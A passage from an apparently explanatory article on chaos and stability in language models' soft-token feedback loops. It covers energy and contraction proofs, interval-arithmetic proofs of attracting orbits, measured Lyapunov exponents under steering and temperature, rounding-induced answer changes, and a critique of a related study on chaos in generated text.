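The first two factors together measure how strongly a change in h(x) moves the average. If only two tokens have noticeable probabilities, p and 1 − p, the largest eigenvalue of Σ/T is p(1 − p)/T times the squared distance between their embeddings. When their scores differ by 1, p(1 − p)/T is 0.025 at T = 10, 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.00045 at T = 0.1. The response is weak at high temperatures because of the factor 1/T, and at low temperatures because one token takes nearly all the probability. But if the two scores are equal, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at every temperature, and p(1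 − p)/T is 2.5 at T = 0.1. A low temperature therefore rules out chaos only where the leading token stays clearly ahead. In four long sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between 0.63 and 1.9.

### Without the transformer, an energy falls at every step

Suppose the transformer passed its input through unchanged, so that h(x) = x. The loop would then be

F(x) = E^T softmax(E x/T),

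the update rule of a *modern Hopfield network* that stores the embeddings as its patterns. This rule has a Lyapunov function:

V(x) = |x|^2/2 − φ(x), with φ(x) = T ln(sum over t of exp(e_t · x/T)).

Jones uses it to show that the loop cannot cycle. The proof takes three steps.

1. Differentiating φ gives the average embedding, so ∇φ(x) = F(x).

2. The matrix of second derivatives of φ is Σ/T. For any vector v, v^T Σ v is a variance and cannot be negative, so φ is convex and lies on or above each of its tangent planes: φ(y) ≥ φ(x) + F(x) · (y − x).

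3. Setting y = F(x), and writing F for F(x), gives

V(F) = |F|^2/2 − φ(F) ≤ |F|^2/2 − φ(x) − F · (F − x) = V(x) − |F − x|^2/2.

Each step thus lowers V by at least half the squared length of the step. Cycles are impossible because they would return V to an earlier value. Since V is bounded below on K, the steps shrink to zero, and every trajectory approaches the set of equilibria.

All 896 coordinates change at the same time. In the older two-valued network, simultaneous updates could make a pair of units alternate forever, even with symmetric weights. The convexity of φ rules out such alternation here.

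A one-dimensional example has two tokens with embeddings 1 and −1, for which F(x) = tanh(x/T). At temperatures above 1, every trajectory converges to zero. At T = 0.5, zero is unstable, and every trajectory that starts elsewhere converges to 0.96 or −0.96. The proof requires tied embeddings. If the model instead scored each token with the other's embedding, the rule would be F(x) = −tanh(x/T), and at T = 0.5 any nonzero state would end up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have untied embeddings, so the energy argument does not cover them even with the transformer removed.

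When the transformer is included, F is generally no longer the gradient of φ, so the proof fails. No other energy can replace V at every setting, because the full loop has cycles at some settings.

### A guarantee at temperatures nobody would use

The full loop is a contraction at high enough temperatures. The variance of numbers that lie in an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's squared length. The largest distance between two embeddings is 1.2109, so Σ stretches no vector by more than 1.2109^2/4, or about 0.367. Let L be the largest factor by which J stretches any vector at any state in K. Then F shrinks every distance in K if

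T > T* = 0.367 L.

Above T*, every trajectory converges to a single equilibrium. If each step multiplies distances by at most k < 1, then |F(x) − x| is a Lyapunov function, and we can write it down without knowing where the equilibrium is. Its value is multiplied by at most k at each step and is zero only at the equilibrium.

Applying this result at a given temperature requires an upper bound on L. Jones proves that L is finite but estimates it only from below, by measuring J along trajectories at 7,936 settings. These estimates imply that T* is at least 2,700 for every steering strength sampled, and at least 56,000 for α = 0.06. At T = 2,700, a token whose score is 30 higher than another's is only about 1 per cent more probable. The loop would then produce nearly the same average of the whole vocabulary at every step, whatever its input.

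The highest temperature with chaos in the unsteered sweeps was about 1.9, less than a thousandth of the smallest estimate of T*. The gap is so large because the bound combines several worst cases: the two most distant embeddings share the probability equally, the transformer stretches its input as much as it does anywhere in K, and the displacement always points in the direction that grows most. Actual trajectories don't meet all these conditions at every step. On one orbit of period 8, each step stretches some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21, but over the whole cycle every small displacement shrinks to at most 0.644 times its starting length.

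Bounds on the largest Lyapunov exponent are much tighter when they cover several steps at once. In 24 sampled settings, Jones compared the exponent with bounds calculated from the Jacobians along the trajectory. For the chaotic settings, the single-step bound was typically too high by 2.72 per step. Multiplying the Jacobians in blocks of 8 steps before taking norms reduced the excess to 0.32, and a single block of 32 steps reduced it to 0.036. But these bounds apply only to the recorded trajectory. A stability proof for all starting states would need similar bounds at every state in K.

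### Attracting orbits with a proof

At α = 0.071674 and T ≈ 0.767, Jones proves that the full map, with all 24 layers and the whole vocabulary, has an attracting orbit of period 8. A state on this orbit is an equilibrium of the map that applies F eight times, so the eigenvalue test applies to the product M of the eight Jacobians. The proof has to control every rounding error, and it does so with interval arithmetic:

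1. Find the eight states approximately, and put a box around each that extends 2^−640, or about 2 × 10^−193, to either side in every coordinate.

2. Calculate ranges that are certain to contain F and its Jacobian everywhere in each box.

3. Apply an interval version of Newton's method. If it maps the boxes into themselves, they contain exactly one orbit.

4. Check that the first state differs from the states one, two and four steps later, so that the period is 8 and not a divisor of 8.

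5. Show that some power of M has norm below 1, which proves that nearby trajectories converge to the orbit.

Step 5 also gives a Lyapunov function for the linearised map. If M^m shrinks every vector z, then the sum |z| + |Mz| + ... + |M^(m−1) z| falls each time M acts, because the smaller term |M^m z| replaces |z|.

A second proof covers α = 0.06468 and T ≈ 0.711, where an orbit of period 2 and an orbit of period 3 both attract nearby trajectories. The bounds on M and M^2 were too large for the proof, because small displacements can grow before they decay, but the bounds on the eighth powers, 1.9 × 10^−8 and 0.0011, were small enough. When the most probable token is printed at each step, the period-2 orbit repeats "is it" and the period-3 orbit repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". Jones proves this too, by showing that these tokens remain the most probable everywhere in the boxes.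 Since both orbits attract, no Lyapunov function can prove that every starting state leads to the same orbit.

The guaranteed regions of attraction are tiny. They contain all states whose coordinates are within 10^−205 of those of a stated centre for period 2, and within 2 × 10^−211 for period 3. At standard double precision, neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are 1.7 × 10^−18 apart, so a program at that precision cannot tell the states in such a region apart. The regions are probably this small because interval arithmetic overestimates ranges at each operation, and a transformer chains together a very large number of operations. In simulations, the loop reaches the period-2 orbit from its usual starting vector, but that vector is far outside the guaranteed region and no proof covers it.

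The paper does not give a running time or price for the proofs. Boxes this small require numbers with more than 640 binary digits, compared with 53 in double precision. For the orbit of period 8, the eight Jacobians have 6.4 million entries in total, and each needs a guaranteed range. A separate program rechecked the final inequalities using exact fractions, but the ranges used in them come from a single run, and the proof relies on the software that calculated them.

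### Measured chaos

Jones mapped the loop's behaviour by running it on grids of settings. Each *cell* is one pair of α and T, and every run starts from the same vector. The program usually discarded 300 steps, then measured the largest Lyapunov exponent over the next 300. It typically counted a cell as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and the state did not repeat with a period of 32 or less. The table shows three of these scans.

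| Model | Steering strength α | Temperature T | Cells | Chaotic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.12 to 0.12 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 16,384 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.060 to 0.082 | 0.68 to 0.91 | 65,536 | 54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 to 0.12 | 1.32 to 1.86 | 16,384 | 21% |

The first two rows use the same model and steering vector, so the share depends heavily on the region scanned. A finer scan of part of the second region, with 262,144 cells, gave a share of 30 per cent.

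Some of these cells look chaotic at first but later settle on a periodic orbit. Jones drew 192 apparently chaotic cells at random from the second scan in the table and 192 from the finer one, and ran them for 100,000 steps. By the end, 176 cells in the first sample and 143 (74 per cent) in the second had not settled. The others settled after between 600 and 97,500 steps. Since some took that long, a few more would probably settle in longer runs. None of these cells has been proved chaotic.

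The chaos appeared in several models and with different steering vectors. Eleven of fourteen models without a mixture-of-experts design, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families, were chaotic without any steering. In the small Qwen model, three random steering vectors made 7.6, 8.3 and 12.5 per cent of cells chaotic, compared with 6.8 per cent for the philosophy vector on the same grid. Changing the prompt moved the chaotic cells around, but some remained under all 22 conditions tested. Qwen2.5-14B was chaotic at more temperatures than the 7B model on all eight test prompts, so larger models are not always less chaotic.

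In the small model, most of the extra growth under steering comes from competition between tokens. Jones compared chaotic cells with nearly unsteered ones at the same temperature. In the chaotic cells, the last stage, from h(x) to the average embedding, stretched relative differences about 13 times as much per step, while the transformer's own contribution hardly changed. The transformer is still necessary, since without it the energy falls at every step. The corresponding test in Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive for the last stage.

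A cascade of period doublings, like the one in gradient descent with large steps, is the strongest evidence that this is real dynamics and not accumulated rounding error. As α changes, an orbit of period 3 doubles its period nine times. The gaps between the values of α where it doubles shrink by a factor that reaches 4.6688. This is close to Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692, which is the limit of that factor for a broad class of maps with a single smooth hump, and rounding errors would not be expected to reproduce it.

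### Coupling two copies

If two copies of the loop each receive a share c of the other's output, with c below 1/2, the average growth rate of a small difference between them changes from λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent of one copy, to λ + ln(1 − 2c). This rate is negative when c exceeds (1 − exp(−λ))/2, so above that value the copies should synchronise on average.

For a cell with λ = 0.098, this predicts a threshold of 0.046, and Jones observed one between 0.045 and 0.05 when the copies started close together. For λ = 0.196 the prediction is 0.089, but at shares of 0.105 to 0.115 differences still grew from about 10^−14 to more than 0.001 several times in 10,000 steps. The prediction uses an average rate, which does not rule out such bursts. To guarantee that the distance falls at every step, (1 − 2c) times the largest stretch of F must be below 1. With a stretch of 21, as on the period-8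 orbit, c would have to exceed 0.476.

### Rounding errors and changed text

A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles other requests in the same batch. Because each addition rounds its result, the order changes the last digits. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic cells of the small model twice in double precision, changing only how requests were grouped into batches. During the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the most probable tokens differed between the two runs in 173 chaotic cells and 7 periodic ones. When the program kept the matrix shapes the same, the two runs agreed to the last bit.

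This agrees with the theory, since small errors die out near an attracting orbit and grow on a chaotic trajectory. But in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the two runs separated within one or two steps in nearly all cells of both kinds, so a difference between two runs at that precision does not show whether the loop is chaotic.

The changes can alter a model's answers. With Soft Thinking at its published settings, Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers to 21 per cent of 256 school mathematics problems when the batch size changed. With ordinary step-by-step text, where the model chose the most probable token each time, 2.3 per cent of the answers changed. However, the model solved only 22 to 30 per cent of the problems with Soft Thinking, compared with 89 per cent with ordinary text. In three reasoning models, almost all the changes occurred on problems where a run hit its length limit.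 On problems where the runs finished within the limit, 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers changed.

Chaos in the loop also does not predict wrong answers in ordinary text. Jones tested 4,000 multiplication problems and found that accuracy was 7.1 points lower when the prompt's loop was chaotic. The difference disappeared after adjusting for problem difficulty. The study did not test any safety property.

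Both this study and the next one are preprints. Jones directed AI agents that wrote and ran the code and drafted text. A separate implementation of the map gave exponents of 0.098 and 0.354 at two chaotic cells, compared with 0.113 and 0.359 in the original. The proofs and most of the detailed analysis concern only the model with half a billion weights.

### Does ordinary generated text show chaos?

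In ordinary generation, the context grows and the model feeds back the tokens it chose, not averages. Jaca, Török and Benedek looked for chaos in this process in *Chaos in reason* (2026). They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning, and always chose the most probable token. They added a random vector of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings, then compared the model's internal vectors and text with those from other runs that started nearby.

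In about 90 per cent of the pairs, both runs at first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their internal vectors could shrink, giving a negative finite-time exponent. Once one token differed, the texts quickly separated and the exponent became positive. An exponential curve fitted the growth in distance poorly, so Jaca and colleagues preferred to count the tokens before the first difference.

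These results show that tiny changes can lead to different answers, which is a weaker property than chaos. A Lyapunov exponent describes infinitesimal displacements. For an answer of any fixed length, a small enough change leaves every token the same, unless two tokens tie exactly for the highest score. Such a change therefore never causes the jump, and the exponents measured before the jump were negative. A jump can also occur in a system that is clearly not chaotic. The earlier map, with F(x) = 0 for x below 0.001 and F(x) = 1 otherwise, sends 0.0009999 to 0 and 0.0010001 to 1 in one step, and both trajectories then stay there.

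Rounding is another problem. Jaca and colleagues used 16-bit numbers and estimated the rounding noise in the internal vectors at about 0.0005. This number is not directly comparable with the length of their perturbation, but it leaves little room for a standard check, which is to reduce the initial distance and see whether the exponent stays the same. An exponent that comes from rounding noise would rise. Jones could vary the distance over a wide range because most of the loop calculations used double precision.

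In another experiment, Jaca and colleagues limited the model to a window of recent tokens. With intermediate windows, the altered prompt dropped out of the window before any generated token differed, and the two texts never separated. With large windows, the prompt remained available and the texts eventually separated. Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the growing disturbance forward. But a prompt that stays in the context affects every step, so altering it resembles changing a constant in the rule more than changing the starting state.

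Jaca and colleagues also found recurring patterns in the internal vectors that resemble those of the Lorenz system, and a dimension far below 1,536, the number of entries in each vector. Lists and other regular text formats produce recurring patterns too, so the patterns are weak evidence for chaos. The researchers say that the largest Lyapunov exponent can't be estimated reliably because tokens are discrete.

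Their measurements inside the network are better supported. The attention and feed-forward parts can stretch small changes at every layer, while normalisation removes the part of a change that only lengthens the vector and rescales the rest. In practice, a change grew over the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. Its size in the middle layers was proportional to its initial size, as the linearised equations predict. Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model with 3.8 billion weights, gave similar results.

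Text can also look more regular than the system that produces it. On one line of settings in the small Qwen model, Jones found 182 chaotic cells. In 65 of them, the most probable tokens repeated exactly throughout 2,000 steps while the state moved chaotically. In the clearest case, the same seven tokens repeated. A double line break was always the most probable token at the seventh position, but its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.
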